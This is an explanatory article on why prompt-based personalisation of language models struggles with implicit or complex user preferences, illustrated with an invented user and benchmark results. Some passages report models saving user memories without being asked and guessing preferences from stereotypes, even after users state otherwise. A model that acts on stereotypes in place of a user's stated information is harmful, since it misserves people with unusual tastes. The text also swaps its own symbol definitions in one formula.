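# Limits of prompt-based personalisation of language models when user preferences are implicit or complex

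## What is prompt-based personalisation, and which preferences are implicit or complex?

Prompt-based personalisation adapts a language model's answers to one person by adding text about that person to the prompt, the model's input. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same for every user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all personalise answers this way when they use details from earlier conversations, such as someone's job, diet or home town.

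Prompt-based personalisation works well for preferences that are easy to state and rarely change. If a user writes "I'm vegetarian", the system mostly needs to include that sentence in later prompts. But people leave many of their preferences unsaid, hold them only in certain situations, or could not put them into words if asked. For these preferences, the text about the user may be missing, wrong or too crude, and even good text may not change the answer in the right way.

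Nadia, an invented user, runs payroll for a building firm. During the day she asks an assistant about spreadsheet formulas and awkward emails, and wants answers of a line or two. In the evening she asks about cooking, mostly bread, and for bread she wants long answers with reasons. She has never stated either preference, but her replies suggest both. When the assistant answers a question about a formula with six paragraphs, she writes "so which column?" and moves on. When it answers a question about rye dough with a five-line recipe, she asks why the dough has to rest, then what happens if it rests overnight, then whether her oven matters.

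### What goes into the prompt

When Nadia types a question, the model receives more than the question. The company behind the assistant has written a system prompt, a standing set of instructions about tone, safety and tools. Call it s. The user profile, which is whatever text the system holds about Nadia, is u, and her question is x. The model turns all of this into a probability distribution over possible answers and samples one answer, y, piece by piece:

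y ~ π(y | s, u, x)

Here π is the model with its weights fixed. Changing u shifts the distribution, so two people who ask the same x can get different answers from the same model. Without u, the answer suits users in general. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes the target of ordinary training as an average over individuals, π_s(y | c) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c)], where c is the context, π_p is what one user would prefer and π_s is the social average.

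*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of personalisation as finding the policy that gives each user the highest expected reward r(x, y, u), a number for how well answer y to input x satisfies user u. The reward depends on the actual person, but a prompt can contain only text about them. A profile can be accurate in every line and still omit the one thing that determines the reward, and such omissions cause much of the trouble with prompt-based personalisation.

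The border between s and u is partly a matter of layout. *MemoryBench* (2025), a test suite for memory systems, uses a plain template with a heading for the user's memories, the memories themselves, the user's input, and an instruction to respond based on the memories. *Reglos* (2026), a personal memory agent, instead puts its recalled notes in the system message. It keeps the 45 highest-ranked items, fits them into 8,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and places a block of rules above them, one of which forbids assuming preferences from demographics.

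The contents of u vary more. *A Survey of Personalization* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes biographical attributes, records of behaviour such as clicks and purchases, and the user's own past writing. In an assistant's prompt, this material usually takes one of the following forms.

| Form of user profile | Who writes it | What Nadia's might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | The user, in a form or in passing | Woman, 41, payroll manager, lives in Leeds |
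| Custom instructions | The user, deliberately | "Use British spelling" |
| Retrieved past messages | The user, for some other purpose at the time | Her question about resting rye dough overnight |
| Summary of past conversations | A language model, in the background | Works in payroll, bakes most weekends |
| Saved memory | The assistant during a chat, sometimes at the user's request | User keeps a rye starter |

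Length appears in none of these entries. A summary could include it, but only if the model that wrote the summary had detected the pattern in her reactions.

Current products mix these forms. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for context in these sources only when that seems likely to improve the response. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation and, on paid plans, can also search old chats on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*; an older version wrote one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Microsoft says that its 365 Copilot saves information automatically and makes inferences from earlier chats.

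Google's version, Personal Intelligence, draws most heavily on a user's other data. With permission, Gemini reads sources such as Gmail and Google Photos. One person's emails and photos can exceed a million-token context window by orders of magnitude, so the system has to select and condense what looks relevant before the model answers. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls this "context packing".

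Prompt-based personalisation is practical because one set of weights serves everybody, and nobody has to train or store a separate model for Nadia. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call fine-tuning, which changes the weights, a "more heavyweight intervention". A new profile can take effect in the next conversation. Because the profile is in ordinary language, the person it describes can read it and object. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini may infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there for a son who plays. The parent can correct this by typing "I don't like golf".

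These advantages have limits. Venkatachary concedes that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The summary that ChatGPT users can read omits some of what the system can use. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, reports that the company had to cut the computing cost about fivefold before offering the system to non-paying users, though the method still costs much less than training a model for each person. Only experiments with users can show whether people prefer the resulting answers.

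### Explicit, implicit and complex preferences

An explicit preference is one that the user has stated in words. Guan and colleagues give it a simple mathematical form. List the dimensions on which answers vary, such as length or formality, and give the user a score between −1 (strong dislike) and 1 (strong liking) on each. Rate every candidate answer on the same dimensions, without regard to who is asking. The user's overall judgment is then the sum of the products:

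R^u(y | c) = (p^u)ᵀ r(y | c)

where p^u is the list of the user's scores and r(y | c) the list of the answer's ratings in context c. Had Nadia told the assistant that she dislikes long answers, it could set her score for length to −0.8, and longer answers would lose.

An implicit preference is one that a person or program has to infer from choices, reactions, writing or incidental remarks. Such evidence is plentiful, but Guan and colleagues also call it noisy, redundant and inconsistent. Nadia's "so which column?" may mean that the answer was too long, that it was unclear, or that she was short of time. OpenAI uses the term for an easier case, in which a user mentions living near San Francisco and suggestions should therefore be local. That user has stated the relevant fact, and the preference follows from it by common sense. Nadia's preference has to be inferred from dozens of reactions,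 none of which is conclusive on its own.

A complex preference depends on context, conflicts with another preference, changes over time or is hard to describe briefly. The scores above can illustrate the effect of context. Suppose that Nadia's true score for length is −0.8 at work and +0.7 for cooking. A system that averages over an equal number of conversations of each kind would give her a score of −0.05, as if she hardly cared about length, although she has a strong preference in both contexts. According to Guan and colleagues, most existing studies nevertheless assume that preferences stay constant across contexts, because the alternative is hard to implement.

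Nadia has other complex preferences. On a weekday evening, she wants the assistant to explain the bread but also wants dinner on the table by seven. In spring she gives up wheat, so half of what the assistant has stored about her baking becomes misleading. She also likes recipes by people who sound as if they have burnt bread themselves, but she can't describe that preference much more precisely.

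A preference can be implicit, complex, both or neither. "Keep it short, unless I'm checking a contract" is explicit but complex. A preference for British spelling that shows in a person's own writing is implicit but very simple. Nadia's preference about length is a useful test because it is both implicit and complex.

### From a reaction to a better answer

For an unstated preference to improve an answer, four steps have to succeed:

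1. Infer the preference. The system has to get from "so which column?" and similar reactions to the idea that Nadia wants short answers at work.
2. Retrieve it. That idea, or the messages behind it, has to be in the prompt when she asks her next question.
3. Decide whether it applies. A question about a payslip calls for the short form and a question about sourdough does not. A question about the cost of catering for the office party could go either way.
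4. Carry it out. The answer has to be short, and still contain what she needs.

The order of the steps can vary. A system that retrieves raw messages leaves the model to infer the preference when it answers, while one that writes summaries infers it in advance and stores the result. Either way, failures compound. If each of the four steps works 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

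Retrieval commonly relies on similarity between texts. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) points out that such a search measures whether two texts share a topic, not whether the old one helps with the new question. It is especially likely to miss preferences about style. For example, Nadia's impatience with a long answer about formulas has no topic in common with next month's question about a tax form.

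An example in *EvoMemState* (2026) separates failures to retrieve a user's preferences from failures to use them. A user's memory holds three notes: a liking for hiking, a later change of preference, and a constraint that rules out strenuous activity. The user asks for holiday ideas. A similarity search may return only the hiking note, and the model then recommends a trip that the user no longer wants and that is physically unsuitable. If the search returns all three notes, the model still has to recognise that the hiking preference is outdated and suggest something like an easy beach holiday. Recommending a hike would then be a failure of use, because the model had the evidence it needed. The hiking note would have been the right one to use if the user had asked what they used to do on holiday.

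Preferences apply to a request to different degrees. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes memories that the model should ignore, memories that may support an answer and memories that should dominate it. For example, a fondness for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and somewhat relevant to a takeaway order, while vegetarianism restricts every dish in the order. Some designers include instructions for judging relevance in the prompt. One template in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a warning that most of the retrieved memories will be off-topic and an instruction to prefer a clean generic answer to a forced personal one.

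A model may give Nadia a short answer by chance, so checking whether it followed her preference requires a comparison. The test in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) compares the model's answer with memory to its answer to the same request without memory. The answer with memory passes only if it reflects the preference in a way that the other does not.

OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT cover several of these steps at once. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. That is a large gain in a year, but ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. The lower score for preferences is consistent with the idea that recalling a fact is easier than acting on it, but the two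 scores come from different tests, so the gap is weak evidence.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the first step in real use. Eighty people, nearly all from Europe and the United States, used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, belonging to 65 of the 80 donors, and traced each one to the message that triggered it.

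Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed a message with a detectable request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96 percent unprompted. A keyword search can miss unusually worded requests, but a larger audit with a broader search found almost the same share. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, searched for requests in four languages and allowed for typing errors. It classed 95.36 percent of the entries as automatic. Both results fit poorly with OpenAI's statement that these saved memories depend on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something.

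Dash and colleagues also measured how faithful the entries were. Their headline figure, that 84 percent were grounded in what the user had said, is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries written by ChatGPT. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47 percent. Ratings by an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts, here GPT-4o) are a better guide. It rated 77 percent of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the judge about 94 percent of the time.

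So ChatGPT took the initiative in saving, but it mostly saved what people had told it. When it did infer something, the inference was small. After one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which the judge considered weakly supported but is a reasonable guess from a single message. In Nadia's case, ChatGPT would need to find a pattern across many messages, split by topic, about something she never mentions. We can't tell from the study how often ChatGPT missed such patterns, because the researchers examined only saved entries and had no list of what it should have saved.

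OpenAI has since changed the system. In April 2025 it added "dreaming", a background process that draws on the chat history as well as the saved list. The June 2026 version builds a profile of the user from many conversations and updates it over time. In principle, that design is more likely to detect a habit like Nadia's. Both audits counted entries in the older list of notes, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

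## Why is it hard to write down what a person wants?

Even if ChatGPT's newer memory system noticed Nadia's habit, it would still have to summarise hundreds of messages in a line or two of text that would apply to every question she asks afterwards. Much of what she wants can be lost in writing that summary, before the model reads anything.

### What a summary can hold

Let r(x, y) be Nadia's own reward function. It is her taste in full, since it scores every answer she might get to every question she might ask. An assistant has only her history, H, which contains evidence about r. A person or program makes the summary, u, from H, so information flows in one direction:

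r → H → u → answer

A summary of Nadia's history cannot contain more information about her than the history does. If two users have identical histories but different tastes, a program that reads only the histories cannot tell them apart. This limit is an instance of the data-processing inequality, I(r; u) ≤ I(r; H), where r is the summary, u is the user, H is the history, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Many users with different histories will also end up with the same summary, such as "prefers short answers". A language model that writes summaries adds general knowledge, such as what bakers tend to like, but that is not further evidence about Nadia.

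How much a summary loses depends on what it leaves out. Say that 70 percent of Nadia's questions are about work, where she wants a short answer 90 percent of the time. The other 30 percent are about cooking, where she wants a long one 80 percent of the time. If her profile reads "prefers short answers" and the model obeys it perfectly, the share of answers with the length she wants is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

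If the profile reads "prefers short answers about work and long ones about cooking", the share is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

The blunt profile still does better than a model that always gives long answers, which would suit Nadia only 31 percent of the time. But the whole gain comes from her work questions. For cooking questions, such as those about bread, the blunt profile cuts the share of suitable answers from 80 percent to 20 percent.

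Even the better profile fails on 13 percent of questions. Sometimes she wants a long answer about work, perhaps because a tax rule has changed, or a short one about cooking because dinner is late. Adding conditions to the profile would cover some of these cases, but ten yes-or-no features of a situation already give 1,024 combinations, and whoever writes the profile has to guess which few will matter. Features of the answer can also interact. Guan and colleagues describe a user who usually prefers short answers but welcomes longer ones when they are highly professional. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which proposes a way to choose records for each request, warns that fixed profiles may "compress away" details that matter only for particular requests.

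### What people can say about their own taste

If Nadia writes the profile herself, she can include things about her taste that her chat history doesn't contain. The inequality above no longer limits her, but she is still limited by how well she can describe her taste. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes writing out preferences as "cognitively demanding and imprecise for complex tastes". The paper gives this as a reason to have users compare answers instead, but doesn't test it.

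*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test. Fourteen people rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 on four scales, one of which ran from budget to luxury. They then chatted with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, about tasks such as choosing a gift. Each conversation began with a fixed question, and participants could then type whatever they liked for about five minutes. The researchers measured how far each reply leaned towards one end of the scale by comparing it with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places.

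When participants could influence the model only by typing, the correlation between their own ratings and the model's replies was 0.03. It was 0.46 when they also had a slider that adjusted the model's internal activity, and 0.59 when the system chose the setting from their reactions to sample answers.

The figure of 0.03 overstates the case against self-description. It comes from 14 short conversations, and everyone used the typing-only version first. Nobody asked the participants to write a careful profile, so the result shows what people convey while chatting, which may be much less than they could convey if they tried. The ratings were also an unreliable standard, because many participants said they wanted something different during the task from what they had reported beforehand. One man's reactions to the sample answers put him far towards the budget end, but he then asked for diamond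 studs. If people's wishes change this much within an hour, they are hard to write down partly because they aren't settled.

Preferences are also hard to write down because words like "detailed" and "luxury" are relative. Bo and colleagues express the user's difficulty as a question: "How much more do I like luxury compared to everyone else?" Nadia can truthfully write that she likes detailed recipes, meaning ones that explain what gluten does overnight, but the model may respond with twelve numbered steps.

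The same problem appears in a much larger collection of texts, the 1,500 instructions analysed in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). People in 75 countries wrote these instructions, which averaged 40 words, for an imagined AI model. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought a model might hold back. The profile "wants truthful answers" would be accurate for all of them, but it would not specify which of these a model should provide.

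Two people who independently coded a tenth of the texts agreed only moderately on which values each text expressed (kappa = 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement arose because they understood a few of the categories differently. Even so, careful readers often inferred different wishes from the same 40 words, and a model that reads a profile has only those words to work from. Respondents also probably left out whatever already worked. For example, few people think to ask for answers in their own language until they get one in another.

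Many respondents attached conditions to their preferences, such as wanting no abusive language "unless expressly requested". The survey had invited them to mention different contexts, so this shows that ordinary users can write conditional preferences when reminded, but not that they would do so unprompted.

### Demographics as a stand-in

When a user has said little, a system can fall back on demographics. Groups do differ on average, but the differences are usually too small to predict much about one person. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested whether a model could predict if someone would agree with a proposition. With no information about the person, the model scored about 50 percent. Demographic details raised the score to 57.5 percent for politics and 63.1 percent for religion, but only to 50.5 percent for a miscellaneous category. The paper tested beliefs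 rather than preferences about answers, and a preference for long recipes probably depends less on background than religious belief does.

In exploratory regressions, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness from AI. Since about half of all respondents asked for it, guessing whether someone did from the fact that they have a master's degree is still not much better than chance.

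*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on people's overall choice between an AI answer and a version edited to reduce harm. This is only weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because the study had just 57 participants and could easily have missed real differences. Some of the estimated gaps between language groups were large.

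Demographics are most useful at the start, when nothing else is available. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the general patterns that link personality to preferences as weak priors, which a user's own statements and feedback should override. "Woman, 41, payroll manager, lives in Leeds" might help an assistant pitch an answer about spreadsheets, but not one about bread.

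### One choice, several reasons

A person's choices between actual answers are evidence of what they want, but they don't show why the person chose as they did. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. One answer is that they would be a great contribution. The other is yes, with a note that they may need individual packaging. Most people prefer the first, which a taste for simplicity would explain. But the same choice could also come from someone who bakes for every school event and already knows about the packaging, or from someone who liked the encouragement.

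A standard model of choice, which Pădurean and colleagues use, shows why one comparison can't settle the matter. Each answer has a list of features, and each user has a list of weights, θ, for how much those features matter. The probability that the user prefers the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z))

where z is the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose the first answer is one unit shorter and one unit warmer, so z = (1, 1). One user cares only about length and has weights (2, 0). Another cares only about warmth, (0, 2), and a third cares about both, (1, 1). In every case θ·z = 2, so all three choose the first answer with a probability of 88 percent. If a system then records "likes short answers", it is right about one of them, half right about another and wrong about the third. A choice between a short, cold answer and a long, warm one would separate them, but ordinary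 conversation may never offer it.

Balepur and colleagues gave nine language models questions with two answers each. For a given answer, each model wrote one sentence guessing what kind of person would prefer it. GPT-4o then used the sentence to pick the answer that such a person would choose. When the largest Llama 3.1 model wrote the sentences, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91 percent of the time.

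The descriptions fitted people's choices, but nobody asked those people for their reasons, so we don't know whether the descriptions were true of them. Two different descriptions, such as "values simplicity" and "likes encouragement", could both have passed the test. The models could also describe someone who might prefer the answers that most people had rejected. A doctoral student who rated 80 of the descriptions found both kinds plausible, but expected the ones for rejected answers to apply to fewer users. A system that guesses the most common reason will therefore often be right, but will tend to be wrong about people with unusual reasons.

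### Surface behaviour and reasoning

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that an accurate profile might still have little effect on how a model processes a request. This is part of a broader case against training on pooled choices. If 60 percent of the people who rate answers like directness and 40 percent want caveats, a model trained on the average learns to be direct. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three respects.

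Gârbacea wants models to learn individual preferences and thinks that prompts can only partly achieve this, because limited context windows force systems to summarise and because prompts "can guide surface behaviors but struggle to reshape underlying reasoning patterns". In Nadia's case, the instruction to be brief will certainly shorten an answer. To shorten it well, the model has to infer what an experienced payroll manager already knows and leave that out, which requires reasoning.

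The claim is plausible, but Gârbacea offers no experiment to support it. VIBE-Bench provides some evidence. Its test set contains 128 invented users, each with a few past chats about work and hobbies. In one task, the user describes a distressing event, and the model has to infer the user's personality from the chats and suggest a suitable way of coping. On average, six open models used the right strategy 21.5 percent of the time with no user information and 24.2 percent with a summarised profile. Gârbacea would predict such a small difference.

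Training did no better on that task. Fine-tuned models produced wording much closer to the reference replies, but used the right strategy only 18 percent of the time. On another task, judging whether a user's job matched their interests, they scored 84 percent, against 62 percent for models given a summarised profile. Training, too, can change the wording without changing the reasoning, so Gârbacea's contrast is too simple. The paper's own recommendation is more moderate, with prompts used for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences.

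### Keeping the whole history

One reply to the information-loss argument is that the loss comes from summarising a user's history, which prompting doesn't require. If Nadia's entire history fits in the prompt, the prompt can include "so which column?" verbatim. Gârbacea accepts that longer context windows make this increasingly practical.

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) tested the idea with 180 multiple-choice questions about invented users. Each user had a history of about 157,000 characters, and the model had to pick which of four replies suited the user best.

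| What the model received | Share of the history's length | GPT-5.6-terra, correct | Claude Opus 5.5, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Short summary | 1.3% | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Long summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Sentences retrieved for the question | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the relevant passage | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

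The short summary did worse than the full history, as we would expect if the reply is right. In one case, a user asked how to treat fine lines. Their history mentioned in passing, in a description of a serum, that they preferred modern formulations to heritage remedies. Even the long summary left this out and focused on the user's interest in art, and both models chose the wrong answer. Both chose correctly when they were given retrieved sentences instead.

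Overall, though, the long summary did almost as well as the full history. It fell 33 points behind on questions in which the user had mentioned a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it, because a summary can keep the preference but omit the request. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 30 such questions.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. Both models scored 15.6 points lower with the full history than with the relevant passage alone, even though the full history contains that passage. The data-processing inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn from a text, but real models are easily distracted. In VIBE-Bench's coping task, the full history reduced accuracy to 18.4 percent, below the score with no history. Shortening a history can therefore help if the system keeps the right part. Hayashi and Shin could supply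 that part only because the test came with labels marking it.

Choosing the right part of a user's history is harder when no message mentions the preference. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers preferences that change after events such as a new job or a diagnosis. For every model, every retrieval method it tested did worse than providing the full history, because a message about a diagnosis rarely resembles a later question about food, for example. When GPT-4.1 answered the questions, a memory that a language model had built in advance worked about as well as the full history, but both scored below 20 percent.

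Using the raw history therefore avoids the loss between H and u, but not the loss between r and H. *CoPersona* (2026) points out that standard methods treat the recorded history as a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it holds everything relevant for predicting the user. Nadia's history doesn't, because it omits the bread questions she takes to her sister, and a verbatim copy of "so which column?" is as ambiguous as when she typed it.

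## Can a model work out preferences that nobody stated?

Sometimes it can. In an October 2026 test of phone assistants, the best model got about three quarters of a user's unstated preferences right when the user's past behaviour pointed clearly to one answer. In tests with weaker evidence, scores are closer to half, and part of each score comes from guessing.

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the phone test on a simulated iPhone. Its invented owner, Jordan Avery, had 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings and workouts. Each assistant received the whole log and had to carry out 130 incomplete requests, such as booking Jordan's usual restaurant for tomorrow. An assistant could work out some missing details from the log, such as which restaurant to book, but could learn others, such as the size of the party, only by asking. For details that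 could be worked out from the log, Claude Opus 5, an earlier version of the Opus 5.5 that Hayashi and Shin tested, chose correctly 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 73.0 percent for Kimi K3 and 67.5 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Much of this came from the log. Without it, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B got about 35 percent of these details right, whether by guessing, asking or accepting an app's default. It got 63 percent right when given the 50 events most similar to the request, and giving it the full log did not improve the score.

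The test made inference fairly easy, though. Where the log held weak or mixed evidence, the researchers edited it until it clearly supported one preference. If someone books the same restaurant most Fridays, a model can identify their usual restaurant by counting bookings. Models did worse on ten tasks in which recent behaviour departed from an older habit, such as when a traveller had switched from window seats to aisle seats. In some of the failures the researchers examined by hand, the model had not identified that there was a preference to infer. The same could easily happen with Nadia, because a model that never treats the length of an answer as a choice won't look for evidence of the length she prefers.

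Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used noisier evidence in *PersonaMem-v3*. They started with more than a million anonymised records of social media activity. About 95 percent of the signals were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. They built 200 users from these records and had GPT-5.5 write the rest of each user's life, including posts, messages and chats. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best overall score, 53.7 percent, working as an agent that searched the user's files. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 percent with the entire history in its prompt.

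Those totals mix inference with other jobs, such as summarising messages, so the scores on individual tasks are more informative. In one task, the model had to rank 16 posts, one of which the user later engaged with. It got 100 points for putting that post first, 63 for putting it second and none for putting it below fifth. The best system averaged 35.3 points, and a random order would average about 18. Even someone who knew the user's tastes perfectly might not score very high, since what a person taps on also depends on mood and the time of day.

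In another task, a model could answer an ordinary question better if it had recognised one of the user's deeper motives. Scores ranged from 41.9 to 65.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. But GPT-5.5 had also inferred most of those motives from the records in the first place, so a model that infers motives as GPT-5.5 does had an advantage.

### Preferences mentioned in passing

Nadia's assistant has to work from chats rather than a log of purchases or taps. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a predecessor of the social media benchmark, is the largest test of that situation. It has 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences between them, and GPT-5 wrote a conversation of two to six turns around each preference. In most of these conversations, the user is asking for help with something else, such as polishing an email that happens to mention what they like to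 eat.

Each user's conversation history is up to 32,000 tokens long. A longer version adds unrelated conversations about code and mathematics to bring it to 128,000. Some preferences change over the course of the history. For example, a user who liked vegetarian recipes takes up a fitness routine and starts asking for high-protein meals. Other preferences belong to somebody else, or the user asks the assistant to forget them.

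The benchmark has 5,000 questions, which a model answers either in its own words or by choosing among four options. All four options are reasonable, but only one suits the user, so random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5 filtered out questions that a model could answer without the history, along with other faulty ones, and only about 30 percent of the drafts were kept.

The paper gives two ranges for the models of the time. In the abstract, "frontier" models score 37–48 percent, and in a later passage the GPT-5 variants score 40–55 percent across multiple-choice and free-answer questions. The abstract doesn't define its range, but it fits the multiple-choice scores that *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists for each model. Apart from GPT-5-nano, whose 33.9 percent is below both ranges, these scores run from 37.5 percent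 for GPT-4.1-mini to 48.7 percent for GPT-5-mini.

In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later tested two newer models with downloadable weights. They also ran the models without any history, which makes the scores much easier to interpret.

| Model | No history | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | – | – | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 38.2% |
| o4-mini | – | – | 38.9% |
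| GPT-5-Chat | – | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 26.6% | 52.7% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 56.9% | – |

Qwen3.5 scored almost as well without any information about the user as GPT-5-Chat did with the full history, which the filtering should have prevented. A newer model may be able to infer the answer from the wording of the options, or Qwen's training data may have included the questions, which have been public since December 2025. The history added only 12 points to Qwen's score and 26 to DeepSeek's, although the two models' scores with the history were about four points apart. Qwen did better on questions about general knowledge without the history (64.4 percent) than with it (51.9 percent).

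When the models had to write their own answers, the history hardly helped. On Lu and colleagues' score for free answers, Qwen went from 0.26 without the history to 0.23 with it, and DeepSeek from 0.29 to 0.30. They explain that the four options in the multiple-choice test show a model what to look for. If one option mentions a dairy-free dessert, the model can search the history for dairy, but Nadia's assistant gets no such hint. The judge, a small Qwen model, may also have affected the results. In the original study, where three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the answers, GPT-5-Chat scored about the same on free answers (46.2 percent) as on multiple choice.

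### Guessing from the group

To check whether models rely on the evidence users give about their preferences, Jiang and colleagues gave their invented users some preferences that fit a stereotype of people like them, some that go against it and some that are neutral. For example, a retired nurse might mention her knitting or a death metal festival. Either would be equally good evidence of what she enjoys, so a model that relied on the evidence would do equally well in both cases.

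Averaged over all the models and both history lengths, accuracy was 48.9 percent for preferences that fit the stereotype, 41.6 percent for neutral ones and 33.0 percent for those that go against it. Chance accuracy was 25 percent, so the models' margin over chance was three times as large for preferences that fit the stereotype as for those that go against it.

A simple calculation shows how guessing could produce this pattern. Suppose that a model finds the preference in the history with probability k and otherwise guesses, and that its guesses about neutral preferences are right a quarter of the time:

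k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.416

This gives k ≈ 0.22. If k is the same for the other preferences, the model's guesses must be right about 34 percent of the time when the user is typical and 14 percent when the user is not. The scores are what one would expect from a model that finds the preference in the history about one time in five and otherwise tends to guess whatever people of that kind usually like. They don't prove that the model works this way, because GPT-5 wrote the conversations and may have left fainter hints about preferences that seemed odd for the person.

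When a hint is ambiguous, a model can sensibly rely on group averages to some extent. But a model that knows only demographics already gives fairly suitable answers to people with typical tastes. Personalisation could help people with unusual tastes the most, and the models did worst for them.

The models did even worse when they had to tell another person's preferences apart from the user's. They scored 17.5 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for the user's own preferences. A model that ignored the history would score about 25 percent, so the history seems to have misled them. For example, if Nadia pasted in a message from her sister, who can't stand rye, a model that made this mistake would stop suggesting rye bread to Nadia. The 17.5 percent has a reported spread of 11.7 points either way, so it may not be below chance, but that spread is too small to explain the gap between 17.5 and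 42.1 percent.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that models inferred users' demographic attributes from stereotypical cues, and that for a number of groups the inference persisted even after the user had said they belonged to a different group. The researchers wrote artificial conversations containing such cues, then examined the models' internal activity and their answers to questions about the user.

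So an accurate line in a user profile may not correct a model's wrong guess. The researchers found an effective remedy using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a model's internal activity. They used the probe to push that activity towards the identity the user had stated, which someone who can only edit the prompt can't do. The experiment tested identity, not preferences, so it shows one way stereotyped answers could arise but doesn't establish that the PersonaMem-v2 errors arose that way.

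### Preferences assigned at random

*APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) introduces a test in which stereotypes do not help a model guess what a user wants. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm, and a preference for or against some quality in answers, such as persuasiveness. A hidden table links traits to preferences and is redrawn at random for every run. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and dislike elaborate ones in the next.

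In symbols, the user's preferences are p_u = C a_u, where a_u lists the user's traits and C is the random table. An LLM judge rates how strongly an answer y shows each quality j, and the answer's reward is

r = Σ_j p_{u,j} J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is the judge's rating for quality j. Every entry of C is as likely to be positive as negative, and none depends on the user or the answer. An answer written without regard to the user therefore has an expected reward of exactly zero. This also cancels out the judge's own tastes. If it overrates persuasive answers, that raises the reward in half of the draws and lowers it in the other half.

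The precaution seems justified. The researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge that rated personalisation as a whole scored these answers higher than ordinary ones.

A user's history in this test contains only two prompts by default, with no reactions to the answers. Those prompts alone are not enough to work out what the user wants, because the link between trait and preference is arbitrary. The test therefore also provides the scores that 4,000 training users give to various answers. To succeed, a method has to identify a new user's trait from their writing and learn from the training users what people with that trait prefer in this test.

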